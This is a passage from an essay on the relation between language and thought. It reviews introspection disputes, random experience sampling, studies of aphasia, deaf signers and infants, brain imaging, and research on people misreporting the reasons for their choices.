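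Wilhelm Wundt, who had founded the best-known psychological laboratory in Germany, called Bühler's experiments a sham. He objected that the subjects could not prepare to observe an experience that took them by surprise, or repeat it to check what they had observed. They also had to think about a hard question while observing themselves think. Bühler's two main subjects were professors of philosophy, and one was Külpe, who almost certainly knew what his own laboratory was finding.

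The observers Edward Titchener trained at Cornell University reported faint images and bodily sensations where the Würzburg observers had found none. Titchener said that even the idea of meaning came to him as a picture of the blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop, digging into something dark and soft. If an observer reported a thought with no image, Titchener could say that the observer had missed the image, or had described what he was thinking about instead of the experience of thinking it. Külpe and his colleagues could answer that the images merely accompanied thought, or that Titchener's training had taught people to look for them.

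Nobody could settle the matter, because each side could reject the other's observers as badly trained, and no measurement independent of their reports could show who was right. Watson thought such training merely makes people "pedantic and insufferably prolix". He challenged believers in imageless thought to show objectively that it occurs.

The observers may have disagreed less than their professors did. In 1993 Christopher Monson and Russell Hurlburt reexamined the published reports and argued that people in both laboratories had described much the same experiences. Titchener's observers, too, had spoken of knowing something without any clear image. The professors disagreed largely about whether such an experience is a thought or a vague cluster of sensations, and more careful introspection wouldn't have resolved that.

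### Interrupting people at random

Hurlburt, an American psychologist, developed a different way of asking. He gives people a beeper that goes off at random while they go about their day. When it sounds, they note what they were experiencing at the last undisturbed moment before the beep. Within 24 hours an interviewer goes through the notes with them, asking exactly what was present at that moment and what wasn't. They repeat this over several days and get better at it. They don't have to choose from a list of kinds of experience, and they may report that nothing was in their mind.

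This method avoids some of Wundt's complaints. People aren't trying to think and observe themselves thinking at the same time, because they don't know when the beep will come. They also don't have to say how they usually think, which they often get wrong. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) hold that many people believe they talk to themselves a great deal, but find little or no inner speech when they examine their samples.

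Some moments clearly contain inner speech. Ellen, a woman in the same paper, was watching a television programme in which the police had wrestled a man to the ground and the sirens kept sounding. At the beep, she was yelling inwardly, in her own voice, for someone to turn off the sirens.

Other moments seem to contain a definite thought but no words. Hurlburt and Sarah Akhter described a woman they called Abigail, who was wondering whether her friend Julio would come to collect her in his car or his pickup truck. She said that no words were going through her mind and she wasn't picturing Julio or either vehicle, but she knew exactly what she was wondering. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking. It is more specific than most of the experiences Murdoch described, and unlike a feeling of suspense, it has a content that can be true or false, since Julio will either come in the truck or he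 won't.

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, measured how common such moments are. They selected 30 students to cover a range of levels of psychological distress, and collected ten random moments from each. Inner speech occurred in 26 per cent of the 300 moments and unsymbolised thinking in 22 per cent. Students were seeing something in their imagination in 34 per cent, had a feeling in 26 per cent, and were paying particular attention to a sensation, such as the colour of a wall, in 22 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 because one moment can contain several kinds of experience. The students differed greatly, and some had no inner speech in any of their ten samples.

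A sample of thirty students at one American university can't show how often people in general think in words. But if Abigail described her episode accurately, it alone would refute Ayer's version of the identity thesis.

Her thought may not have been wordless. She could have used a few words and forgotten them before writing anything down. Or she may have confabulated, giving a sincere but false account of her experience. Carruthers suggested in the 1990s that people sometimes interpret themselves without realising it. Suppose a man is looking at the price of a box of cereal when the beep sounds. He says he was thinking, without words, that it costs too much. A stranger beside him would probably have guessed the same, and he may be guessing too, but so fast that it feels like remembering.

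Hurlburt answers that his method leaves little opportunity for confabulation. People describe one moment soon after it has passed, and he doesn't ask them why they did anything, since that is when they are most inclined to make up explanations. He also points out that many of them are surprised by what they report. Some first say that they were thinking "in words", and notice that there weren't any only when the interviewer asks which words. If they were just reporting what they expected, they would report much more inner speech.

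This is a good answer to the objection that people repeat their own theories of how they think, but a weaker answer to the objection that they adopt the interviewer's theory. Someone who is asked which words were present, and can't say, learns over several days of interviews that wordless thinking is an acceptable answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interviewed one of Hurlburt's volunteers jointly with him for a book published in 2007, and still doubted afterwards that the details of her reports could be trusted.

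Carruthers's explanation also works less well if Abigail was doing something unconnected with Julio when the beep sounded, because nothing in front of her would have led a stranger to guess that she was wondering about a truck. She might have inferred it from her memory of what she had been thinking just before, but that earlier thought would need its own explanation.

Brain scans offer a partial check on reports of inner speech. In 2016 Hurlburt and several colleagues used the beeper with five people in a scanner. When the volunteers reported spontaneous inner speech, a brain region that processes sounds had been more active. When the researchers told the same people to say words silently, activity fell in that region and rose in a frontal region involved in producing speech. The reports of spontaneous inner speech therefore corresponded to a change in brain activity, though five people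 is a very small sample. Because the two kinds of inner speech differed, experiments in which people talk to themselves on request may not tell us much about how they normally do it.

A defender of inner speech could still reply that Abigail's words were there but unconscious. No report could refute this, but it gives up the original reason for believing that people think in words, which was that they notice themselves doing so. It also brings the defender close to the view of Fodor, who would ask why the unconscious symbols should be English.

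### People who report little inner speech

If thinking always took place in inner words, people with few of them should have trouble thinking. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan tested this in 2024. They used a questionnaire to find 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, and compared how the two groups did on four tasks.

- They tried to remember short lists of words in order, some of which sounded alike or had similar spellings.
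- They looked at pairs of pictures and judged whether the names of the things in them rhymed.
- They switched between adding and subtracting, sometimes with no signal to remind them which came next.
- They judged whether two animal silhouettes were the same, which tests whether thinking of a category such as "cat" affects what people see.

The group with little inner speech remembered fewer words and found the rhymes harder. The groups didn't differ reliably in switching between sums or in comparing the silhouettes. Among people who said they had talked out loud to help themselves remember, the difference between the groups disappeared.

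The first two tasks are about words, and inner speech is an obvious way to do them, by repeating the list or sounding out "sock" and "clock". People who only believed that they had little inner speech would have no reason to do worse at rhymes, so the result suggests that the questionnaire measures a real difference in inner speech. The switching task is more informative about thinking in general. Earlier experiments had suggested that people keep track of what to do next by telling themselves "add" or "subtract", but those who seldom talk to themselves managed about as well, perhaps by tapping a finger or picturing the sign.

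Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech, which suggests that some people have none. In a commentary the following year, Andreas Lind questioned whether such people exist. The study compared people with low and high scores for inner speech, and someone with a low score may still talk to herself occasionally, or without noticing. People in the low-scoring group evidently have some way to tell that two names rhyme, since the group got many of the pairs right. Hurlburt would add that questionnaires are a poor guide to how much inner speech anyone has. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that people who report much less inner speech perform as well as others on some tasks and worse on some that depend on how words sound.

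### Keeping the inner voice busy

Researchers can also try to block inner speech in people who normally have it. They ask someone to solve a problem while repeating a word over and over or "shadowing" a recording, which means repeating the words as she hears them. If she does much worse than usual, inner speech may have been helping her. But doing any two things at once is hard, so a good experiment also has people solve problems while doing an equally difficult task that doesn't involve words, such as copying a rhythm.

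Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson published the best-known study of this kind in 1999. An adult stood in a small rectangular room with three white walls and one blue one, and watched the experimenter hide an object in a corner. She then closed her eyes and turned round until she lost her bearings. After opening her eyes, she had to find the object.

Suppose the object is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement, so the shape of the room narrows the search to two corners. Only the blue wall distinguishes them. Earlier experiments had found that rats and young children searched both corners about equally often, as if they couldn't combine the colour of the wall with the shape of the room. Adults normally went straight to the correct corner.

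Adults who had to shadow speech behaved like the young children and often went to the opposite corner. Adults who had to clap along with a rhythm still used the blue wall. The researchers concluded that people need language to combine the two kinds of information, using a phrase like "left of the blue wall". Carruthers relied on this finding for his proposal about modules.

Later experiments have considerably weakened the claim that people need words to combine colour and shape. Young children use the coloured wall in a larger room but not in the small one, although their language is the same in both. Fish, which have no language, also use a blue wall when trained to find the way out of a tank. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the experiment with adults and found that shadowing speech did much less harm when people had clearer instructions or a larger room. People whose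 second task was spatial instead of verbal also had difficulty. It seems that the adults in the original experiment could combine colour and shape without words, but that shadowing made it harder for them to notice or remember that the wall was useful.

Studies of how people understand one another's beliefs have followed the same pattern. In 2007 Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers reported that adults who were repeating speech as they heard it failed a wordless test of whether they could recognize someone's false belief, while adults tapping a rhythm passed. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe later made the rhythm task as demanding as the speech task, and the two then impaired performance about equally.

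Nedergaard, Lupyan and Mikkel Wallentin reviewed 101 studies of this kind in 2023. They found that inner speech probably helps people remember or sort things that have familiar names, remind themselves what to do, and do sums. The cashier, for example, would find her column of figures much harder to add if she had to repeat "Monday, Monday" at the same time. They found less evidence that language helps people combine different kinds of information, reason about detailed shapes that are hard to name, or understand what others believe.

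These results count against the claim that all thinking is inner speech, because people can still do a great deal of thinking while repeating other words. They aren't conclusive, since someone who says "Monday" aloud may slip in a few inner words between repetitions. Saying a word also occupies the parts of the brain that handle speech sounds more than those that handle grammar and meaning, so a defender of the identity thesis could claim that she is still using English sentences in a soundless form. That claim is more about something like Dupre's I-language than about inner speech, and people who have lost much of their language after a stroke provide a better test of it.

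### Reading inner speech from the brain

Recent work on brain implants provides the objective evidence that Watson wanted, at least for inner speech. In 2025 Erin Kunz and her colleagues published a study of four people with severe paralysis from a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons had implanted tiny electrodes in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles, so that a computer could help them communicate. Earlier systems worked when patients tried to speak, but Kunz's team asked them only to imagine speaking.

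The imagined words produced patterns of activity much like those of attempted speech, only weaker. The researchers trained a computer program to recognise these patterns and choose the most plausible English sentence. When participants imagined sentences made from a list of 50 words, the program got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong.

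Watson was therefore partly right about the connection between inner speech and the movements of speaking, but he was wrong to look for it in the tongue and throat. When these people imagine a word, the part of the brain that controls the muscles used in speaking is active, much as it may have been in Smith while he lay paralysed.

The team also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. Participants counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen, and the program could detect number words while they counted, which suggests that they were silently counting in words. In another task they had to remember a sequence of arrows, and the signals contained more information about the sequence when they used a verbal strategy than when they pictured it.

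The device recognises patterns that a participant has already produced many times while imagining known words, and it relies on a model of English to fill in what the signal leaves unclear, so it does not read thoughts in general. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the participant's favourite film quotation was, the output was mostly gibberish. Perhaps the participants were thinking in images or without symbols, or their inner speech was too fast and fragmentary for the program. The program can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it can only turn whatever signal it receives into words.

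## Whether thinking survives without language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. In its most severe forms, it affects grammar as well as speech, and people have as much trouble with written sentences as with spoken ones. If they can still think, then thinking isn't silently speaking a language such as English. Studying them also tests the idea that thoughts are structures built by the same system that builds sentences.

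### Arithmetic without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men still understood many single words, and each matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture. But S.A. and S.O. couldn't name any of 60 pictured things aloud, and P.R. could name only one. When the men heard "The man killed the lion", they did no better than chance at choosing between two pictures, one in which the lion was the victim and another in which the man was.

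Arithmetic has its own grammar. Reversing 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping "man" and "lion" in "the man killed the lion" changes who dies. Brackets group numbers much as words are grouped in a sentence. The researchers therefore gave the men sums, written in figures, whose answers depend on order and grouping.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences like "The man killed the lion" (out of 100, where guessing would give about 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
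| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums in which the brackets affect the answer (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The three men made a fair number of mistakes with brackets, but only seven in total came from ignoring them. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right, for example, gives 24 instead of 6.

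They could also apply a rule repeatedly to its own results. When S.O. was asked for a number between two whole numbers, and then for a larger one still below the upper limit, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on. Yet he couldn't put together a phrase, let alone a sentence that repeats a rule in the same way, such as one about "somebody's daughter's daughter".

The men do not seem to have calculated by silently reciting number words, as the cashier does when she adds. If they had, they would probably have made far more mistakes, because S.A. counted out the right number of counters for only 76 per cent of spoken number words, and S.O. for only 67 per cent of written ones. Both scored 100 per cent when they saw digits instead.

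These results count strongly against the view that exact calculation takes place in English. They don't count against Ayer, because figures are symbols too, and a man who writes "2.99" is using them intelligently. They also don't settle whether Dupre is right about the I-language, the inner system that builds sentences. Varley and colleagues allow that one system might handle the structure of both sentences and sums. In that case, brain damage might have cut that system off from words but left it still able to use figures.

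### Causes, beliefs and pictures

Varley and the psychologist Michael Siegal had already studied how S.A. reasons about causes and about what other people believe. *Global Aphasia and the Language of Thought* (Adams, 2020) describes this work and a later study of another man, M.R. In the test of causal reasoning, the men put drawings in an order that told a sensible story, such as the stages of building a house. M.R. scored at the 64th percentile, better than most people without brain damage.

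To test whether S.A. understood other people's beliefs, a researcher might show him a pillbox that contained buttons and ask what someone else would think was inside. To explain the question, she first had him guess how many balls were in a bag while she held up a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". Then he counted the balls while she held up a card that said "really". S.A. made some mistakes but scored well above chance, and M.R. got all five of his questions right.

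Some psychologists think children learn to understand false beliefs by mastering sentences in which one clause sits inside another, such as "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard". Apperly, Samson and colleagues tested a patient, P.H., who had difficulty with such sentences, among others (*Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, 2006). He still judged false beliefs almost perfectly, and he also succeeded on a wordless test of what one person believes about another's belief.

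Boston University's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* reports that 22 per cent of participants with aphasia were impaired on one wordless false-belief task and 36 per cent on another. But people with worse aphasia were not significantly more likely to fail, which suggests that damage to something other than language caused at least some of the failures.

Adams worries that the patients may understand more English than the tests show. Varley told him that explaining a task to them often took gestures and drawings as well as words. Once a patient understood the task, he might have represented it to himself in some remnant of English. Adams also points out that Varley had studied fewer than ten people, and that their injuries may have differed. The small number matters less than in a survey, because one person who thinks without language is enough to refute the claim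 that nobody can.

Another experiment makes it harder to attribute the patients' success to a remnant of grammar. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with severe aphasia who judged whether pictured events were plausible, such as a policeman arresting a criminal, or implausible, such as a criminal arresting a policeman. They did nearly as well as other people of their age, but did badly when they had to match sentences to pictures. So they could think about who was doing what to whom, even though they could no longer work it out from a sentence.

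### How researchers find a person's language regions

Because strokes damage whatever lies in their path, researchers also look at healthy brains. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The language regions don't occupy exactly the same place in everyone, so a typical experiment locates them separately in each person:

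1. The volunteer reads ordinary sentences and then strings of invented words while lying in the scanner.
2. The researchers mark the regions that respond more to the sentences. These are mostly on the left side of the brain, and they respond whether people listen, read, speak or write.
3. The volunteer does a task that needs some kind of reasoning, and an easier version that needs less of it.
4. The researchers check whether the marked regions respond more to the harder version.

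Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, used this method to study logic in 29 adults, though not every volunteer did every task. In one task, people saw that the list 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7 and that 6, 8 became 8, 6, 8, and tried to discover the rule. In another, they looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns. The third consisted of short arguments about a block. Each started from a rule, such as that the block can't be yellow if it is large:

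- **Easier:** People read that the block was large, and judged whether it followed that it wasn't yellow.
- **Harder:** People read that the block was yellow, and judged whether it followed that it wasn't large.

Reading sentences instead of invented words raised activity in the language regions by about 1.55 per cent. Discovering a rule instead of applying one raised it by 0.26 per cent, a small but statistically reliable effect. The harder patterns and arguments did not reliably change it. Outside these regions, discovering rules and comparing patterns engaged a network that people use for many demanding tasks, while the harder arguments engaged a separate set of regions.

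The result for the arguments is less decisive than it looks. The language regions were active during both the easier and the harder arguments because people had to read them. If people also kept the premises in mind as English sentences, and another region did the extra work needed for the harder arguments, the scans would have looked the same. The other two tasks avoid this problem because they contain no sentences to reason about.

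Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia. S.A., who is now 78 and has taken part in such research for more than thirty years, discovered 19 of 25 number rules. G.S., who was 50, discovered 39 of 40. Neither differed reliably from people without aphasia. On a standard pattern-completion test they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, far above the average for their ages. They couldn't attempt the arguments about blocks, which had to be read, so the study tested no patient on purely deductive reasoning.

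The language regions are sometimes active even when people think without words. In the experiment with the policeman and the criminal, healthy adults showed more activity in these regions when they judged whether a pictured event was plausible than when they attended only to how the picture looked. Perhaps people put what they see into words out of habit, but the patients' success suggests that they don't need to.

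### The argument that language is for communication

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*), discuss arithmetic, logic, planning, understanding computer code and working out what others think. For each, they cite patients who can do it despite severe aphasia, brain scans that show little activity in the language regions, or both. They conclude that adults don't need language for any form of thought that researchers have tested, though they accept that someone may yet find one that requires it.

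Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language isn't enough for thought. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often speak well but have an intellectual disability, and brain damage can impair someone's reasoning while sparing their language. They also cite Down syndrome, which is a weaker example because many people with it find grammar particularly difficult. These cases are less relevant to the identity thesis, which doesn't require that everyone who uses symbols fluently reasons well.

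The rest of the article is about how languages are built. Frequent words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Languages also tend to keep grammatically connected words close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between connected words add up to 13. If English put its verbs last but kept its prepositions where they are, the total would be 22. In all 37 languages examined in one study, connected words are closer together than chance would predict. Shorter distances make sentences easier to say and understand.

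Chomsky has argued that language is mainly for thought, because a system designed for communication would surely avoid ambiguity. Fedorenko and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, because ambiguity lets a speaker reuse short words and leave the listener to work out the meaning from context, while thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous at all. Fodor used much the same observation about thoughts to argue that they aren't English sentences. Chomsky could reply, as Dupre does, that only the pronounced words are ambiguous.

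Even if languages developed their present form because it suits communication, people might still need them for thinking. Accountants may have shaped written numerals to keep records, but other people still rely on those numerals to do long division. The patients and the scans therefore give much more direct evidence than the length of common words about whether thought needs language.

### Critics and replies

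Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, answered that language, like art, has no purpose. He argued that it "creates thoughts", which people chiefly communicate to themselves. If this claim is meant to cover all thoughts, it is hard to reconcile with the case of S.A., who still has new thoughts about patterns and number rules that he has never seen before.

*Language and Thought* (2025) questions whether the efficiency of language shows that it is for communication. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that a brain, unlike a speaker, doesn't need to compress its thoughts, because it has much more capacity than a voice. But leaving out detail can also help someone think. If the cashier thinks of her figures as prices and ignores who bought what, she has less to keep track of. Leaving out detail might therefore make language useful for thinking as well as easy to transmit.

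In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that language gives people compact ways to represent abstract ideas such as exact numbers, and that people who learn a language inherit abstractions that earlier speakers worked out. Kean and colleagues agree that words can help in this way, but note that figures and diagrams can too. They also say that learning an idea through language doesn't show that we think in language, just as learning one by sight doesn't show that we think with our eyes.

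Other critics dispute what counts as a language region. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue in a letter that the neural basis of language is spread across the whole brain, and that researchers overlook much of it because they average people's scans and subtract one condition from another. Fedorenko and two other colleagues published a reply in 2025. Locating the regions in each person separately partly answers the complaint about averaging, though the method still relies on subtraction. If the critics are right, the scans can't show that people reason without any of the brain's resources for language. But the more of the brain we count as part of language, the less surprising it is that thinking uses some of it. A region that helps people follow a story by picturing the scene may be needed for understanding language without containing any words or grammar.

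Larger groups of patients pose a further challenge, because those with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on some reasoning tasks. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, expected worse aphasia to go with worse exact arithmetic but not with worse estimation. Kean and colleagues reply that language and reasoning regions lie close together, so a large stroke often damages both. That would produce the correlation even if language and reasoning didn't depend on each other. But this closeness wouldn't explain how S.A. could calculate if he needed his language regions to do so.

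### Children without a usable language

S.A.'s case shows that an adult can think after losing most of his language. But he had spoken English for decades, so it doesn't show that he could have learned to think without language. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that number words may help children acquire ideas about number that they can later use without words. A defender of the dependence thesis can say the same of ideas about beliefs and causes, or point out that S.A. still has some language because he understands many words. To test the thesis properly, we need people who never had a language.

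Deaf children with hearing parents may go years without a language if nobody around them knows a sign language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and come to know a great deal about the world, although some of their reasoning develops late. But they are rarely without symbols. Many invent gestures, known as home sign, to use with their families, as Ballard did before he began to wonder about the origin of the world. Their cases are therefore a better test of whether thinking needs a language like English or Spanish than of whether it needs any symbols.

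The delays show up in tests of false belief. Brenda Schick and her colleagues reported in 2007 that deaf children of hearing parents did worse than hearing children, even on versions of the test with few words. Deaf children who had learned to sign from birth, because their parents were deaf, did as well as hearing children. So the delay came from too little language, or too little of the conversation that language makes possible, not from deafness.

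Nicaragua provided an unusual chance to study this in adults, because deaf children there began to develop a new sign language when special schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first group grew up with an early form that had few signs for thinking or knowing, and younger children later enriched it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas showed members of both groups picture stories in which somebody doesn't see an object being moved, and asked them to choose the picture that completed each story. Most of the younger signers chose the picture in which the person looks where the object had been, but most of the older signers, who were in their twenties, did not.

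When the researchers returned two years later, the older signers were using more signs for mental states and did much better on the stories. They had lived among other people all their lives, so social experience alone had evidently not been enough. They may have improved because the new signs gave them a way to represent beliefs, or because they could now talk with others about what people think. Either explanation gives language an important role in learning about minds. Neither implies that they had no thoughts before, when they were already using their language to tell people things.

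### Exact numbers without number words

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, apparently not even "one". In a 2008 study, Michael Frank and three colleagues, including Fedorenko and Gibson, tested how well the Pirahã could match quantities. When an experimenter laid out a row of up to ten spools, people could put down the same number of balloons, which they could do by pairing each balloon with a spool. When he hid the spools before they responded, or dropped objects one by one into a can, they were often slightly wrong, and more so with larger numbers.

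Frank and his colleagues called number words a "cognitive technology". On this view, the Pirahã can understand that two rows match exactly but have no tool for remembering an exact quantity. Peter Gordon had reported in 2004 that they made errors even when they could see the objects, and a later study found the same kind of error, so it is uncertain whether they always match visible rows exactly.

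The Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers in daily life, which might explain their results just as well as their vocabulary does. Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by studying four deaf adults in Nicaragua who held jobs and used money but had never learned a conventional language. They communicated by home sign. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, the number was often only roughly right if there were more than three. They also made mistakes when they only had to put out as many objects as they had been shown. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did not have this difficulty.

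The evidence is mixed. In 2008 Brian Butterworth and his colleagues reported that Aboriginal Australian children who spoke languages with very few number words did about as well on several number tasks as Aboriginal children who spoke English. Some of the children may have remembered a small group of counters by their positions, though this method would not help much with knocks on a table or objects in a can.

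Together with the three men's arithmetic, these results suggest that people learn to think about large exact numbers by acquiring a counting system, but don't need its spoken words afterwards, as S.A. shows by using figures instead. This supports what Lupyan and colleagues say about number. It also gives the identity thesis some support, since the thought that there are exactly nine spools may require some symbol for nine. That support doesn't extend to thinking in general, because the home signers could tell a large pile from a small one and presumably knew whether they had been paid.

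### Infants and the hidden flower

Infants can't talk, so studying them is another way to test whether thinking develops before language. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues published experiments in which infants of 12 and 19 months watched films of two toys, such as a dinosaur and a flower, whose tops looked identical. A screen hid both toys, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top showed and nobody could tell which it was. Then the dinosaur came out from behind the screen, so the cup had to contain the flower.

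Infants looked longer when the film ended by revealing a dinosaur in the cup than when it revealed the flower, which suggests that they had expected the flower. In a comparison film, they could see from the start which toy went into the cup, so they had nothing to work out. When the dinosaur appeared outside the cup, their pupils widened more in the first film than in the comparison, as people's pupils often do when they are thinking hard. An unexpected ending can't explain this, because the infants hadn't yet seen what was in the cup.

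It is less clear that they reasoned, "It's the dinosaur or the flower. It isn't the dinosaur. So it's the flower." They might have kept track of two toys and, once they saw where one was, assigned the other to the only place left. Carey (2023) argues in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?* that there is no good evidence that creatures without language have symbols for "or" and "not". In an earlier experiment, she and Shilpa Mody hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups. They then showed children that one cup was empty, which made its partner the only cup certain to hold a sticker. Children of two and a half didn't reliably choose it.

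This dispute doesn't affect whether the dependence thesis is true. An infant who expects a flower in the cup has an expectation that can be true or false, however she came to have it, so it is a thought in the sense used here. Infants of 12 months can hardly have the kind of communication that Davidson required, although they understand some words, and a determined defender of the thesis could say that they have the beginnings of a language.

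### Whether such performances are thought in the full sense

Davidson held that belief requires understanding that a belief can be mistaken, so he could answer that the infant doesn't *believe* that the flower is in the cup. She is in a state that leads her to look longer at a dinosaur, and we describe this state with a sentence of our own because we have no better way.

If a defender of the thesis reserves the word "thought" for creatures with a language, neither infants nor any experiment can count against the thesis. People who hold that infants think then need disagree with the defender only about how to use the word. To make a substantial claim, the defender has to describe what infants lack without mentioning language, and there has to be some way to find out whether they lack it.

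Understanding error is a reasonable candidate for an ability that goes with language. Suppose an infant expects a flower and sees a dinosaur. She might conclude that she was wrong, or that somebody switched the toys. If she can tell these apart, she should sometimes act differently, for example by looking again at whatever misled her if she thinks she was wrong, and searching for the missing flower if she thinks the toys were switched. If children and animals without language never drew this distinction in any wordless test, and children began to draw it as they learned to talk, Davidson would have found a real difference that goes with language.

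Davidson would still need to show that a creature that doesn't understand that beliefs can be false has no beliefs at all, rather than just no beliefs about beliefs. The older Nicaraguan signers make this hard to accept. If they failed with the picture stories because they didn't understand false belief, his argument implies that they had no beliefs when Pyers and Senghas first met them, and acquired some over the next two years. He could reply that they understood error well enough in daily life, and that the stories were a harder test. That may be true, but then he can't use failure on such stories as evidence that a younger child or an animal doesn't understand error.

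## Whether people say what they think

Infants can't say what they think, and adults who can often don't. Suppose the friend in the new coat asks the woman outright whether to keep it or take it back to the shop, so that nobody could treat the reply as a ritual noise. The woman's answer might fall short of her thoughts in four ways:

- She may lie, and say that the coat suits her friend.
- She may leave something out. "It looks warm" is true, but she has kept quiet about how ugly it is.
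- She may not know her own reasons. She admits that she dislikes the coat, but can't say why.
- She may confabulate. She says sincerely that the colour puts her off, when what really puts her off is that a teacher she hated wore a coat with the same cut.

In the first two cases she knows what she is holding back. In the last two she is being as frank as she can.

### Lying and the readiness to speak frankly

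One lie, such as the woman's "It suits you", refutes the claim that what people think is what they assert. An omission also refutes it, because the woman thinks the coat is ugly but doesn't say whether it is.

Hardly anyone has held so crude a view, and a defender of the identity thesis can say that a liar, like Neurath's Otto, tells himself one thing and other people another. A man who has told his employer for years that he has a degree may say so again in a meeting without silently adding that he hasn't. This is not a clear counterexample, because he may only *believe* at that moment that he has no degree, without thinking about it, and the identity thesis concerns episodes of thinking. A better counterexample is a liar who has to invent details while he talks. If a colleague asks when he graduated, he must choose a year that fits his age and his earlier stories, and he may start answering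 before he has finished working it out. It is hard to talk silently while talking aloud, though he could fit a few silent words into the pauses.

The defender can also appeal to dispositions, as Ryle did, or to Sellars's idea that a silent thought is a readiness to speak candidly. On this view, the woman counts as thinking that the coat is ugly because she would say so if she were speaking frankly. But to speak frankly is to say what one thinks, so the explanation uses the notion it was supposed to explain. We could replace "if she were speaking frankly" with "if she had nothing to gain or lose", but some people flatter strangers for no reward. If we add that she must want to tell the truth, she will say what she *believes* to be true, and the explanation is circular again, as Chisholm and Geach described. This circularity is a problem only for someone who hopes to define thoughts by what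 people would say. A defender who claims that thinking *is* such a readiness can leave psychologists to find out how to recognise it.

Sincere error raises a different problem, because a sincere speaker is not holding anything back. If people's thoughts are whatever they would frankly say, their frank accounts of their own thinking should be right. But a false account is not always a counterexample. When the woman says she dislikes the coat for its colour, she does think the colour is the reason, so her words match one of her thoughts. They conflict with the defender's view only if her memory of the teacher was also a thought, and not just something in her past that made her wince.

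### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a famous demonstration that people misreport their reasons. In what they presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

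In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the answers they were meant to suggest, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, since about half of the suggested answers would have come up without the pairs.

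Nisbett and Wilson drew a much wider conclusion from studies like these. They proposed that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, rather than by remembering how they chose. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be repeating a common theory about why people enjoy parties, after a quick check that his worst enemies weren't there.

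Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. Five things varied: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each of the five had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such things would affect their own ratings.

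The women did no better than the people who were guessing, as they should have if they were looking into their own minds. For intelligence, the women's reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 and the guesses at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For the other three ratings, the women's reports bore almost no relation to the actual effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the guesses were no better. The two groups agreed closely on all four ratings, even when both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is no evidence of introspection if an outsider could have produced it too.

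None of this contradicts the identity thesis. A shopper who chooses the right-hand pair needn't have thought "That one is on the right", silently or aloud. Position can influence her choice without her thinking about it, just as a headache can make her choose more hastily.

### How well people know what drives their choices

Nisbett and Wilson admitted the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they had been no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect.

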